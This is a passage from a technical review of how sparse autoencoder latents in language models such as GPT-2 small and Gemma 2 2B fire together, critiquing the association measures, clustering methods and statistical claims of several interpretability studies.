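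Levinson tried nine combinations of λ₂ and σ². The best, with λ₂ at 0.3 and σ² at 1, reduced mean absolute φ by 7.5 per cent, to about 0.00210, but increased reconstruction error by 9.3 per cent. All three settings with λ₂ at 1 increased mean absolute φ, by 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, which contradicts his statement that the effect grows steadily with λ₂. On Gemma 2 9B, the effects on φ were small and mixed.

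### Checking the 7.5 per cent reduction

Levinson also trained four ordinary SAEs independently. Their mean absolute φ was about 0.00215, with a spread of 0.00001. He takes this small spread as evidence that the reduction of 0.00017 is not random variation between training runs.

But the ordinary SAE that Levinson uses as the baseline, at 0.00227, is higher than the other four by 12 times that spread. The best penalised SAE is only 2.3 per cent lower than those four, and the other eight penalised SAEs all have a higher mean absolute φ than they do. The best setting may also look better than it is, because he chose it largely for its low φ in the same scan.

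His strongest evidence comes from controls that used the alternating training with λ₂ set to 0. He found no systematic difference between these and the 0.00227 baseline. Some unidentified difference in procedure may therefore have raised φ in the baseline, the controls and the penalised SAEs, in which case most of the 7.5 per cent could still be due to the penalty. Several runs with and without the penalty, under otherwise identical conditions, would settle the question.

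The significance test can't show that the penalty caused the difference between the two SAEs. Its t statistic of −53.1 treats each of the 209 million pairs as a separate observation, but all the pairs come from just these two trained SAEs. The test shows only that the two differ, as any two training runs might.

Levinson argues that changes in firing frequency can't explain the result, since φ corrects for frequency and both SAEs have a mean L0 of 64. φ doesn't correct for frequency completely, because its limits depend on frequency, but he also found that the two SAEs had similar frequency distributions. The variance of L0 is a more serious concern. He reports that the penalty shrank the positive associations and left the negative ones mostly unchanged. By the L0 identity, if frequencies stay the same and the sum of the covariances falls, L0 must vary less between tokens. Some of the reduction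 in association might therefore come from a more even number of active latents per token rather than from cleaner concepts. The shuffling test could distinguish the two.

Levinson found some independent evidence that the penalty makes latents cleaner. A language model used each latent's description to tell real examples of its firing from altered ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score was 0.248 with the penalty and 0.230 without, but the penalised latent scored higher in only 51.6 per cent of matched pairs.

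He also gives examples of latents that the penalty seems to have split. In the ordinary SAE, one latent covers both senses of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too". The penalised SAE has a separate latent for each sense, and their φ values with the original latent are 0.710 and 0.799. The split is incomplete. If the two new latents were uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the original could add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.14. The φ between the new latents must therefore be at least 0.14, which would make them one of the most strongly associated pairs in the dictionary.

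## Groups of latents that fire on the same token

Pairs of latents that fire together more often than chance predicts may form larger groups with a common subject. Clarke and colleagues searched for such groups in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, then examined what the members do together.

### From pair counts to clusters

For GPT-2 small, the study compared seven SAEs, each twice as wide as the last, from 768 to 49,152 latents. For Gemma 2 2B, it used Gemma Scope SAEs, most with about 16,000 latents. It converted the pair counts to Jaccard similarities to reduce the influence of dense latents.

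The similarities form a graph in which each latent is a point and the strength of each link is the similarity between the two latents it joins. Most links are very weak, so the researchers delete all those below a cutoff. This splits the graph into groups in which a chain of links joins any latent to any other. The researchers use a binary search to choose a cutoff that leaves at most 200 latents in the largest group. Latents with no remaining links count as isolated, and the other groups are the clusters.

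Suppose latents A and B have a similarity of 0.6, B and C 0.3, and C and D 0.5. A cutoff of 0.2 puts all four in one cluster, while raising it to 0.4 separates A and B from C and D. In the single cluster, A and D may never fire together, because their links through B and C are enough to group them.

For each cluster, Clarke and colleagues collected text that activates its latents and kept only those latents' activations. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Tokens that produce similar combinations of activations lie close together in the resulting plots.

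### What happens as dictionaries get wider

In GPT-2 small, the mean number of active latents per token rises with the width of the SAE and levels off at around 30. Clarke and colleagues compared how often pairs of latents fire together with how often they would if they fired independently. Many pairs fire together much less often than expected, and some fire together more often. Pairs that fire together more often than expected become rarer in wider SAEs. *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, the abstract of a talk by Clarke, says this is probably due to feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent.

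The evidence for excess spread is best in the narrow dictionaries. Even with only 10 active latents per token, the 768-latent SAE would average over 300 joint firings per possible pair in 2 million tokens. The 49,152-latent SAE, with 30 active latents per token, averages about 0.7. At that level, sampling noise alone would spread the observed counts widely around the baseline. If both SAEs had 30 active latents per token, the wider one would need about 8 billion tokens to average as many joint firings per pair as the narrower one does in 2 million.

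In wider SAEs, clusters are also smaller and contain a smaller share of the latents, although this share eventually levels off. Clarke and colleagues conclude that clustering is mainly a feature of small SAEs with coarse latents. But the limit of 200 latents per cluster is arbitrary and much stricter for large dictionaries, since 200 latents make up 26 per cent of the smallest dictionary and 0.4 per cent of the largest. Meeting the limit in a large SAE may require deleting many links that would survive in a small one, which would isolate more latents even if the associations were equally strong. Using the same Jaccard cutoff for every width would show how much of the trend remains.

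In Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues also compared SAEs of the same width with different L0 values, so the limit was the same share of each dictionary. Clusters were smaller when L0 was lower. This comparison avoids the problem with width, but it tests the effect of L0 rather than the effect of width.

Other clustering rules involve different arbitrary choices. Bhalla and colleagues, who count two latents as co-occurring if they fire in the same sample of text, ran the Leiden algorithm on their top 1 per cent of pairs. This algorithm can split a connected graph into groups with denser links within them than between them, so one stray link doesn't necessarily merge two clusters. After dropping groups of fewer than four latents, they had 814 clusters. Rerunning either method with a different cutoff would show which clusters depend on it.

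### Days of the week

The first section described eight day-of-the-week latents from the first layer of GPT-2 small. They form what Clarke and colleagues call a hub-and-spoke cluster. The spokes are the seven latents for single days, and the hub is the latent that marks a missing leading space. On "Monday" without a leading space, the hub and the Monday latent are about equally active.

In the PCA plot, the days form several concentric rings, each in weekly order. Full names that follow a space are on the outside, names without a space are in the middle, and abbreviations such as "Mon" are in the centre. Points are farther from the centre when the day's own latent fires more strongly. The Friday latent, for instance, is more active on "Friday" than on "Fri", which Clarke and colleagues suggest may reflect certainty about the day.

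Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had already found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small, but they grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. They argue that two latents could reconstruct a two-dimensional feature such as a circle only if both were active at once. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE is likely to learn many latents with similar directions that each cover part of the feature.

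Latents that divide up a circle in this way should rarely fire together, and the spokes mostly don't. The co-occurrence search grouped the days only because each spoke is linked to the hub, the latent for the missing space. Without the hub, the search would probably have left seven isolated latents. The weekly order of the ring can't come from the pair counts either. If the spokes never fire together, the count is zero for every pair of days, so the order presumably comes from the decoder directions or from weak activations on neighbouring days.

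Engels and colleagues also tested whether such a group can be broken down into simpler features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active at the same time. For two-dimensional data, their separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two axes at any rotation, and their mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band along a line. The days score 0.95 bits on separability and 0.475 on mixture. Typical clusters have lower separability scores and higher mixture scores, so the days are a strong candidate for a single two-dimensional feature. If so, the joint firings of the seven spokes describe how the SAE divides one feature, not how seven features interact.

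Clarke and colleagues found a similar hub for months of the year, which also marks a missing space. Other hubs in the same layer distinguish "ise" from "ize" spellings, words ending in "ist" from those ending in "ism", and singular from plural nationalities, such as "German" and "Germans".

### "One of", "some of" and "all of"

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fire on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. The hub latent fires in every case, and the spoke latents include one for "some of" and one for "all of". The relative strength of these two shifts gradually with the amount expressed, from "many of", where the "some of" latent is stronger, to "almost all of", where the "all of" latent is stronger.

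Co-occurrence can identify the group, but a table of joint firings would lose the quantity, which is encoded in the activation strengths. If the hub and both spokes exceed the threshold on "many of" and on "almost all of", the two tokens have identical rows in the table.

A sparser SAE on the same layer, with a mean L0 of 22 instead of about 80, has a similar cluster of five latents, but the categories are much more distinct. A tighter limit on active latents may lead the SAE to use one latent for each case instead of a mixture, although this is only one example.

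A cluster for ordinal words in layer 21 provides better evidence that latents are sometimes easier to interpret as a group. Three of its latents look redundant because "first" dominates their top examples. Clarke and colleagues wrote prompts with equal numbers of each ordinal from "zeroth" to "tenth", so that the common word "first" would not dominate. One of the three latents still favoured "first", but the other two responded about equally to all the ordinals.

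### Uses of "how"

A cluster of five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small fires mainly on "how". Clarke and colleagues distinguish between "how" in questions ("How did you guys meet?"), "how" of degree ("how difficult this issue is"), and "how" of manner ("how doctors can ethically use"). One latent responds mainly to questions, another to degree, and two to manner.

On clear examples, the latents for one use dominate. On ambiguous examples, the activation is split between the latents for different uses, and the rest of the cluster fires weakly. One ambiguous example contains "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model's uncertainty about the meaning activates several latents at once.

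The plot marks examples that contain a question mark, but a question mark after "how" can't affect the activation on "how", because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. A sentence that is clear when read in full may still be ambiguous at "how". To test the uncertainty explanation, one could show people only the text up to "how", ask them to guess how the word is used, and see whether their disagreement predicts how evenly the latents share activation.

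### Composition or ambiguity

Clarke and colleagues sort their clusters into two broad kinds. In composition, each latent represents a different property, and all the properties apply. For example, one latent represents Monday and another represents a missing space. In ambiguity, the latents represent alternative readings, and usually only one is right.

Composition and ambiguity can produce the same pattern of activations. The "some of" and "all of" latents trade off gradually, as do the latents for different uses of "how". The paper treats the first case as composition, but "many of" lies between "some of" and "all of" on a scale and doesn't mean both. This looks more like interpolation between two reference points than a combination of separate properties, and it can occur in unambiguous text.

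Clarke and colleagues propose using SAE width to distinguish composition from ambiguity. A small SAE might have one latent for "red" and one for "circle", which must fire together on a red circle. A larger SAE could learn a "red circle" latent, so composition should become rarer with width. Ambiguity clusters might instead grow, as the SAE learns latents for finer meanings that could each fit the same token. But they also think a large SAE might learn separate latents for each ambiguous combination, which weakens this prediction. They have not yet tested how the two kinds change with width.

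Changing the text would more directly test whether the joint firing comes from ambiguity or composition. If it comes from ambiguity, adding earlier context that settles the meaning of "how" should leave only one reading active. Latents that fire together through composition should continue to do so however clear the text is, as long as both properties apply. The shape of the cluster may also help. A property that combines with mutually exclusive alternatives should form a hub whose spokes aren't linked to each other, while competing readings should be linked to one another. But the spokes in the quantity cluster also fire together, so shape alone won't always distinguish the two cases.

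Simple composition seems to be less common than the clusters suggest. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" in a fixed sentence. If the latents simply combined, those active on "shovel" would stay on and those for "yellow" would join them. In 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each, the added adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's latents, and more adjectives switched off more of them.

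SAEs can in principle do better. On artificial data built from known features, Bolik and colleagues found that sufficiently wide SAEs activated roughly the union of the latents for the separate features. A TopK SAE can do this only up to a limit, because it activates a fixed number of latents.

Some of the losses on real text may be minor. Of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80 per cent had a value near zero on the noun before the SAE applied its cutoff, and few had strongly negative values. Adding an adjective also moves the noun to a later position, which could change some latents for reasons unrelated to meaning. Still, the size of the loss suggests that a search for strong co-occurrence finds combinations of latents that keep firing together but misses those in which one latent switches off or replaces another.

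### Related latents outside the clusters

Clarke and colleagues found a cluster in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B for the number words "two" to "ten" but not "one". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction in the model's activations, to detect all ten words. The latent for "one" matched the probe's direction best but rarely fired with the other number latents, so the clustering procedure had handled the co-occurrence counts correctly. Clarke and colleagues suspect absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some tokens.

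The GPT-2 small cluster for months leaves out "May", although the SAE has a latent for it. The page gives no cause, but the way Jaccard similarity treats hubs could produce such a gap. Suppose each month appears 1,000 times, with 50 appearances lacking a leading space for May and 100 for every other month. The hub fires on all 1,150 month tokens without a leading space. Its similarity is 100/2,050, or 0.049, with an ordinary month and 50/2,100, or 0.024, with May. A cutoff of 0.03 would isolate May, even though the hub works the same way for every month.

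The researchers picked their examples by eye. In Gemma 2 2B, they looked through PCA plots of clusters with five to seven latents for ones they could interpret, so the examples show that interpretable clusters exist but not how common they are. They also found Gemma clusters generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2 small, and the most active latents on the relevant tokens were often outside the cluster.

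Labels chosen this way can be wrong. One Gemma cluster fires on possessives, and Clarke and colleagues interpret its three extremes as named people or groups, generic people, and nonhuman things. Spelling separates the first two better than those labels do. All eight examples printed for one extreme end in a bare apostrophe, and they include the names "Jones'" and "Majors'" as well as "plaintiffs'" and "sellers'". The eight for the other all end in an apostrophe and "s", and they mix "Fisher's" with "Buyer's" and "Owner's". In a fairer test, people would label real clusters and random groups of equally frequent latents without knowing which were which.

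*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) starts with known grammatical categories, selects a group of latents for each part of speech, and tests the groups on new text. Most of the groups fire on at least 95 per cent of the tokens in their own category. Many also fire on tokens in other categories, so even a reliable group need not correspond to a single grammatical class.

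### Communities across layers

Balcells and colleagues looked for groups that span all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Their graph has about 300,000 latents, with links only between adjacent layers. They used the Leiden algorithm and the older, related Louvain algorithm to find communities with high modularity. Modularity is the share of link weight inside communities minus the share expected if the links were random but each latent kept its total link weight.

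The simplest communities are chains with one latent per layer, like the panic latents in the first section. Others branch. In one, a latent in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a latent in layer 4 responds only to "evidence" in court. Another community runs from a general latent for "special" to one for the word in law enforcement titles. Balcells and colleagues describe this as specialization in later layers. It could also arise because each layer has its own SAE, and one SAE may split a feature that another represents with a single latent.

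In the illustrated branching communities, latents in the same layer have decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. The algorithm didn't use these directions, so their similarity is independent evidence that the members are related. But not every community has a single subject; one combines the names "Allen" and "Adams". The results also depend on the similarity measure, the cutoff, the algorithm and whether links have weights.

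Correlations between latents can reveal labelling errors. An automatic label described one latent as responding to padding or cushioning, but the latent had a correlation of 0.99 with another for flat objects used for writing or gaming. Inspection showed that the first latent responds to the words "pad" and "pads".

Some small groups of latents resemble logic gates. In the Estonia example from the first section, which resembles an AND gate, both lower latents fire at least 99.8 per cent of the times the upper latent fires. To find OR gates, Balcells and colleagues looked for groups in which the upper latent almost always fires when any one of the lower latents does. In one example, two latents in layer 0, one for organizations with "Life" in their name and one for terms such as "MetLife" and "Half-Life", both lead to a latent for "Life" in layer 1.

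These conditions test only half of what defines each gate. A latent for one Estonian politician would also fire only when the Baltic and Estonia latents do, but it would not fire on most tokens where both are active, as a true AND would. Similarly, a latent that fires on every token would meet the OR condition with any two lower latents, even though a true OR never fires when both are inactive. Checking either gate requires knowing how often the two lower latents fire together, which a table that pairs latents only across layers does not include. In an ablation check, Balcells and colleagues found that similarity is at least a weak guide to causal effect.

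### Triples and larger sets

Eight latents can form a cluster even if no token makes all eight fire. In the days cluster, usually no more than two fire on the same token. Pair counts don't determine how often three or more latents fire together, as the next table shows for two invented corpora of a million tokens.

| Latents active | Tokens in corpus A | Tokens in corpus B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 20 | 0 |
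| 1 and 2 only | 0 | 20 |
| 1 and 3 only | 0 | 20 |
| 2 and 3 only | 0 | 20 |
| 1 only | 80 | 60 |
| 2 only | 80 | 60 |
| 3 only | 80 | 60 |

In both corpora, each of the three latents fires 100 times and each pair fires together 20 times. Any clustering method based only on these counts would therefore group the latents in the same way for both corpora, even though all three fire together 20 times in corpus A and never in corpus B.

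Pair counts can also match those of independent latents when triple counts do not. Suppose a quarter of tokens activate only latents 1 and 2, a quarter only 1 and 3, a quarter only 2 and 3, and a quarter none of them. Each latent fires on half of the tokens and each pair on a quarter, as they would if the latents were independent. Three independent latents would also fire together on an eighth of tokens, but these three never do.

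To find structure beyond pairs, one needs to know how many triples the pair counts already imply. The standard baseline is the pairwise maximum-entropy model, which matches every single and pair frequency and otherwise assumes as little as possible. It has the same form as the Ising model in the discussion of indirect association. For three latents, it requires that

n₁₂₃ · n₁ · n₂ · n₃ = n₁₂ · n₁₃ · n₂₃ · n₀

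where each n is the number of tokens on which exactly the listed latents fire, and n₀ is the number on which none does. If t is the number of tokens with all three, the counts in the table give

t(60 + t)³ = (20 − t)³(999,760 − t)

The solution is about 18 tokens on which all three latents fire. Full independence would predict one such token in a million corpora of this size. Corpus A's count is therefore far higher than independence predicts, but the pairwise co-occurrences already imply almost all of it. Corpus B is more surprising because it is missing about 18 expected triples.

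Researchers in other fields have used this baseline. *Searching for simplicity* (2010) applied it to the letters in four-letter words and found that pairs account for about 92 per cent of the reduction in entropy relative to choosing letters independently. *Higher-order statistical structure in perfume item combinations beyond a pairwise maximum-entropy model* (2026) found 287 triples that occur more often than the model predicts and 177 that occur less often. The same pairs of items recurred across these triples more than the frequency of individual items in them would explain.

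Nobody seems to have published a test of whether three SAE latents fire together more often than their pairs imply. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) describes higher-order co-occurrence across latents as largely unexamined, and its own graphs connect tokens instead of latents. *PolySAE* (2026) comes closer. Its decoder includes learned interactions among three latents. For pairs that interact strongly but seldom fire together, it finds the third active latent with the highest interaction score. The resulting triples are easy to interpret, but the score comes from the decoder's weights, so it doesn't show that the three fire together more often than their pairs imply.

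Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied how latents interact in their effects on the model's output. They removed different subsets of 16 active latents and predicted the effect of each removal. In all 18 combinations of model and task, adding terms for pairs improved the predictions more than adding the same number of randomly chosen terms for triples. Sixteen latents form 120 pairs and 560 triples, so the comparison left out most of the triples. It suggests that a typical pair matters more than a typical triple, but it doesn't show how often either occurs.

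A test on firing counts would be practical within known clusters. A cluster of seven latents has only 128 possible firing patterns and 35 triples, so a researcher could fit the pairwise model exactly and would need far less text than for a whole dictionary. Variation in L0, the number of latents active on a token, can shift triple counts away from the pairwise prediction even when no three latents have a special relationship. Comparing tokens with similar L0 would reduce this problem.

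## Groups of latents that fire in the same document

Counting co-occurrences by block or document links latents that fire on the same subject, even if they never fire on the same token. For example, a latent for Python function names and one for error messages both fire in text about code. These counts also reflect what the corpus's writers tended to mention together.

### How many pairs a block holds

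The SAE that Li and colleagues used has a mean L0 of 41, so a token with that many active latents holds 820 pairs. The number of pairs in one of their 256-token blocks depends on how many different latents fire in it at least once. If latent i fires on a share pᵢ of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the expected number is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)²⁵⁶]

The next table evaluates this for 16,384 latents. The uneven rows use the 1/(i + 23.5) curve from the discussion of firing frequencies, rescaled to an L0 of 41. The last row assumes that firings come in runs averaging four tokens, so each latent has about 64 independent chances to fire in a block instead of 256.

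| Assumption | Latents in a block | Pairs in a block | Share of possible pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal frequencies, scattered firings | 7,760 | 30 million | 22% |
| Uneven frequencies, scattered firings | 4,470 | 10 million | 7% |
| Uneven frequencies, runs of four | 1,640 | 1.3 million | 1% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since text stays on a subject for a while, although the run length is a guess. Applying Li and colleagues' activation cutoff of 1 would lower all three estimates.

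Even 1.3 million pairs is far more than the block's 256 tokens contain when counted separately. At 820 pairs each, the tokens contain about 210,000 joint firings, so at least 84 per cent of the block's pairs are latents that never fire on the same token in that block. Across 200,000 such blocks, the average possible pair would co-occur about 2,000 times, compared with about 310 times if the same text were counted by token.

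The SAE's limit on active latents per token hardly restricts how many are active in a block, so that number varies between blocks. This variation pushes associations upward, just as variation in L0 does. In the last row of the table, the net association between latents becomes positive once the standard deviation of active latents per block exceeds about 33, which is only 2 per cent of the mean, and real blocks almost certainly vary more than that.

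### How a shared subject creates association

Topic models, an older family of methods for analysing text, describe how a shared subject produces co-occurrence. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) compares SAEs with the best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation. In that model, each document has its own mixture of topics, and each topic is a probability distribution over words. The model generates each word by drawing a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. Two words can therefore appear in the same documents just because they share a topic, like the contract and court latents discussed under indirect association.

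Suppose two latents fire only in legal documents, and each fires in half of those documents, independently of the other. The next table shows how their measured association changes with the share of legal documents in the corpus.

| Legal share of corpus | Observed over expected | φ | NPMI | Jaccard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
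| 50% | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The model, the SAE and the two latents are the same in every row. A researcher with a general web corpus would report a strong association between the latents, while one with a corpus of contracts would report none. Jaccard is the same in every row because it ignores documents in which neither latent fires. Adding unrelated text therefore doesn't affect it, but it also doesn't show that the latents are independent within legal documents.

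### Code, mathematics and English in Gemma 2 2B

Li and colleagues looked for large groups of latents that fire in the same blocks. They call these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. They computed an affinity score for every pair of latents and applied spectral clustering, which treats the scores as links in a graph, uses the graph's eigenvectors to give each latent a few coordinates, and groups latents whose coordinates are close. The user chooses the number of groups, so choosing two produces two lobes even if the latents don't naturally form two groups.

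With two lobes, the dictionary splits into roughly equal parts, one active on code and mathematics and the other on English. With three, the English part mostly divides into a lobe for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. To label the lobes, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents from the Pile through the model, recorded which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing in each block of text, and compared the results with the Pile's record of each document's source. The comparison shows what the lobes respond to, but it doesn't show whether other text would produce the same lobes, because the co-occurrence counts also came from the Pile.

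All five association measures recovered the code-and-mathematics lobe. The phi coefficient (φ) produced the lobes that best matched the geometry of the dictionary, meaning the directions of the decoder columns, which are not used in the counts. A likely reason is that firing frequency badly distorts the other measures at this scale. A latent that fires on a random 1 per cent of tokens appears in 92 per cent of 256-token blocks. Two unrelated latents of this kind have a Jaccard similarity of 0.86 but a φ of zero.

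### What 954 standard deviations rule out

Li and colleagues measured in two ways how well these groups match the geometry of the latents' decoder directions. In one, they clustered the latents again by the cosine similarity of those directions and calculated the adjusted mutual information between the two groupings. This score measures how well a latent's group in one grouping predicts its group in the other, beyond chance. It was 954 standard deviations higher than with randomly shuffled group labels.

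In the other, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 80 per cent of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. On the remaining 20 per cent, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers given random directions.

Both results rule out a lucky match between unrelated co-occurrence and geometry. They are weaker evidence of how close the match is, because the number of standard deviations also depends on the size of the dictionary. If both groupings split 16,384 latents in half, shuffled labels produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.00006. A score of 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match, would then be enough to reach 954 standard deviations. Two groupings would get that score by agreeing on about 64 per cent of latents, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

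The tests also do not establish what causes the match. Feature splitting produces families of latents with similar directions, which fire in similar documents. Many small families could make lobes predictable from geometry even without any larger organization. They would also raise the classifier's accuracy, since members of the same family may appear in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole families from training would show how much accuracy remains.

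Firing frequency is another possible cause. In a different SAE on the same layer, Li and colleagues found that latents that fire at different frequencies differ in how closely their decoder directions align with the main directions of variation in the activations. Frequency also affects co-occurrence scores. The shuffle they used does not remove frequency's contribution, but shuffling lobe labels only among latents of similar frequency would.

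### Searching a dataset for unexpected links

Jiang and colleagues use document-level co-occurrence to study the text itself. They pass each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of the 65,536 latents in an SAE at layer 50 fire anywhere in it. They then look for pairs of latents that have high NPMI but labels with dissimilar meanings, since a link between "dog" and "pet" would be expected.

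*Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the project, reports a mean L0 of 121 for the SAE and about 2 billion candidate pairs. It warns that many high-scoring pairs do not reflect links between concepts, either because a label is poor or because a single token activates both latents. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a language model to remove latents with purely grammatical labels. In real datasets, they can also drop pairs that mostly fire on the same token or on consecutive tokens, which are the pairs that token-level studies look for.

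Besides the 1,000-text test described earlier, they planted artificial links in a corpus of 10,000 texts. The method found relevant pairs even when only 0.1 per cent of the texts contained a link. For comparison, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the corpus in ten batches of 1,000 texts and asked for up to ten correlations per batch. The next table gives the number of batches in which Gemini found each link.

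| Planted link | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball rules and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economic opinion and academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economic opinion and conservative slant | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The test was easier for the SAE in one respect, because Jiang and colleagues found the relevant pairs by searching the labels for keywords such as "Croatian" and "emoji", which requires knowing the answer. Someone without that knowledge would have to pick the relevant pairs out of the full list of candidates.

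On real data, the researchers searched 5,000 comments from CivilComments and 5,000 texts from the Pile for pairs of latents with NPMI above 0.6 and label similarity below 0.2. To verify a pair, they had a language model write new labels for both latents and judge which of 1,000 texts contained each concept. They then recalculated NPMI from these judgements. The SAE's pairs generally scored higher than random pairs of latents, correlations proposed by a language model, and pairs of topics from a correlated topic model.

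The topic model was at a disadvantage because Jiang and colleagues counted a topic as present if it was among a document's top five out of 100, which gave every document exactly five topics. Fixing the number makes topics negatively associated on net, as it does for latents in a TopK SAE. If all topics were equally common, the average pair would co-occur 19 per cent less often than independence predicts. A threshold on each topic's share of the document would have made the comparison fairer.

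A link with a high verified score isn't necessarily interesting. Among the language model's own proposals for the Pile, the claim that scientific papers use specialized terminology scored 0.94, while the claim that comments criticizing media bias also discuss Russian interference in elections scored zero.

In CivilComments, latents for offensive language co-occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, question-and-answer latents co-occurred with software latents in discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Biographical latents co-occurred with category-list latents in Wikipedia articles that included their category tags. Stack Exchange and Wikipedia are major sources for the Pile, so these two pairings reflect how its compilers assembled it.

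The search may miss an association because the SAE has no latent for one of the concepts. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the smaller planted-link test with SAEs for Gemma 2B, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents recovered none of the links, and one of about 65,000 recovered some, with much more noise. The smaller dictionary had no latent labelled as Croatian or Slavic.

### Using clusters to predict what training will change

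Bhalla and colleagues used their 814 clusters to predict how a preference dataset would change a model. They built the clusters from samples of the SAE's training text, then applied them to Dolci, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. If the latents in a cluster fire more in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, training on Dolci should make the model express the cluster's concept more often.

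A test on Llama 3.1 8B compared responses sampled before and after training. The predicted and observed changes agreed closely (R² = 0.9). For example, the clusters indicated that Dolci rewards complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model scored lower on safety. A separate method, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt and forms its groups differently, reached an R² of 0.58.

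This is good evidence that the clusters are useful beyond the text that produced them, since the SAE's training text did not include Dolci. It is weaker evidence that co-occurrence found the right groups, because averaging over many latents removes noise however they are chosen. Random groups of the same sizes might also predict well, and repeating the analysis with them would show how much the clustering adds.

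Another difficulty is that mutual information ignores whether an association is positive or negative. Suppose one latent fires in 30 per cent of samples, all of them code, and another fires in a different 30 per cent, all of them fiction. Their normalized mutual information is 0.22, almost as high as the 0.24 for the two legal latents above when legal text makes up a tenth of the corpus. Both pairs could be in the top 1 per cent, and the graph would then link the code latent to the fiction latent. Dropping pairs with a negative φ before clustering would prevent this.

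### One textbook at four scales

Winnicki and colleagues built graphs of latents from a biology textbook at four levels, from sentence to chapter. They weighted links by Jaccard similarity and kept each latent's strongest neighbours, then compared the graphs with the book's table of contents.

| Unit | Match with chapters | Match with subchapters | Link weight within a chapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
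| Sentence | 2.01 | 0.85 | 87% |
| Paragraph | 2.19 | 0.84 | 81% |
| Subchapter | 1.11 | 0.23 | 58% |
| Chapter | 1.00 | 0.25 | 23% |

The match scores are a scaled form of mutual information and can exceed 1. The last column is the share of total link weight that comes from links between two latents most associated with the same chapter.

Counting by chapter does worst on both measures of how well chapters are recovered. A chapter is long enough to activate most general biology latents at least once, so these latents look closely related to one another in every chapter. A table with one row per chapter also has very few rows. With 20 chapters, Jaccard similarity can take only 129 different values, so a great many pairs tie. Sentences and paragraphs are short enough to separate subjects, and there are enough of them to rank the links.

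Part of the match comes from how Winnicki and colleagues selected the latents. They favoured latents that concentrate in particular parts of the book, and they acknowledge using chapter and subchapter boundaries in the filtering. They did not use the boundaries to build or arrange the graph. A graph of which words share a sentence would probably recover many of the chapters too, because words such as "lung" and "trachea" appear mostly in one place. Without comparing the two graphs, it is hard to say how much of the structure depends on the language model.

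They also describe a link between a latent for "yellow" and one for national parks. Most of the sentences that activate both mention Yellowstone, so the count is correct but reflects a place name rather than an association between the colour and parks. To catch such cases, their labelling procedure compares sentences in which both latents fire with sentences in which only one does.

### Whether the groups belong to the corpus or the model

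Jiang and colleagues give the clearest evidence that associations between latents can come from the corpus. They used the same reader model and SAE to study responses written by five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and looked for pairs of prompt and response latents whose association rose with each generation. One such pair led them to test whether newer models more often personify objects during role-play, and they found that newer models do, with GPT-5 doing so almost every time. Because the reader model and SAE stayed the same, the rise in association must come from the text.

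A model can learn associations from its training data. In 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompt co-occurred with latents for "hope" in the response. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which the data's creators had requested as a formatting instruction. The co-occurrence counts suggested that Tulu 3 might learn to write this sentence, and tests with new prompts confirmed that it had. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was trained on other data, never wrote it. Tulu 3 also added the sentence to some coding answers when the problem had several parts and a character.

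Evidence also suggests that the groups reflect more than the corpus. Li and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder directions tend to have a higher φ, and that this tendency is stronger at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B than at layer 0. If the text is the same, the difference must come from the model or its SAEs. Many latents in early layers respond to a single token, so similar directions there may reflect similar spelling more than a common subject. By layer 12, the model has had more layers in which to combine a token with its context.

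A stricter test would be to train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights and count its latents over the same blocks. Such a model has learned nothing about programming, but some of its latents would still respond to tokens that are common in code. If these latents formed a code lobe that matched their decoder directions as well as in the trained model, word use alone could explain the lobes that Li and colleagues found. A much weaker match would suggest that training had organized the model's features by subject.

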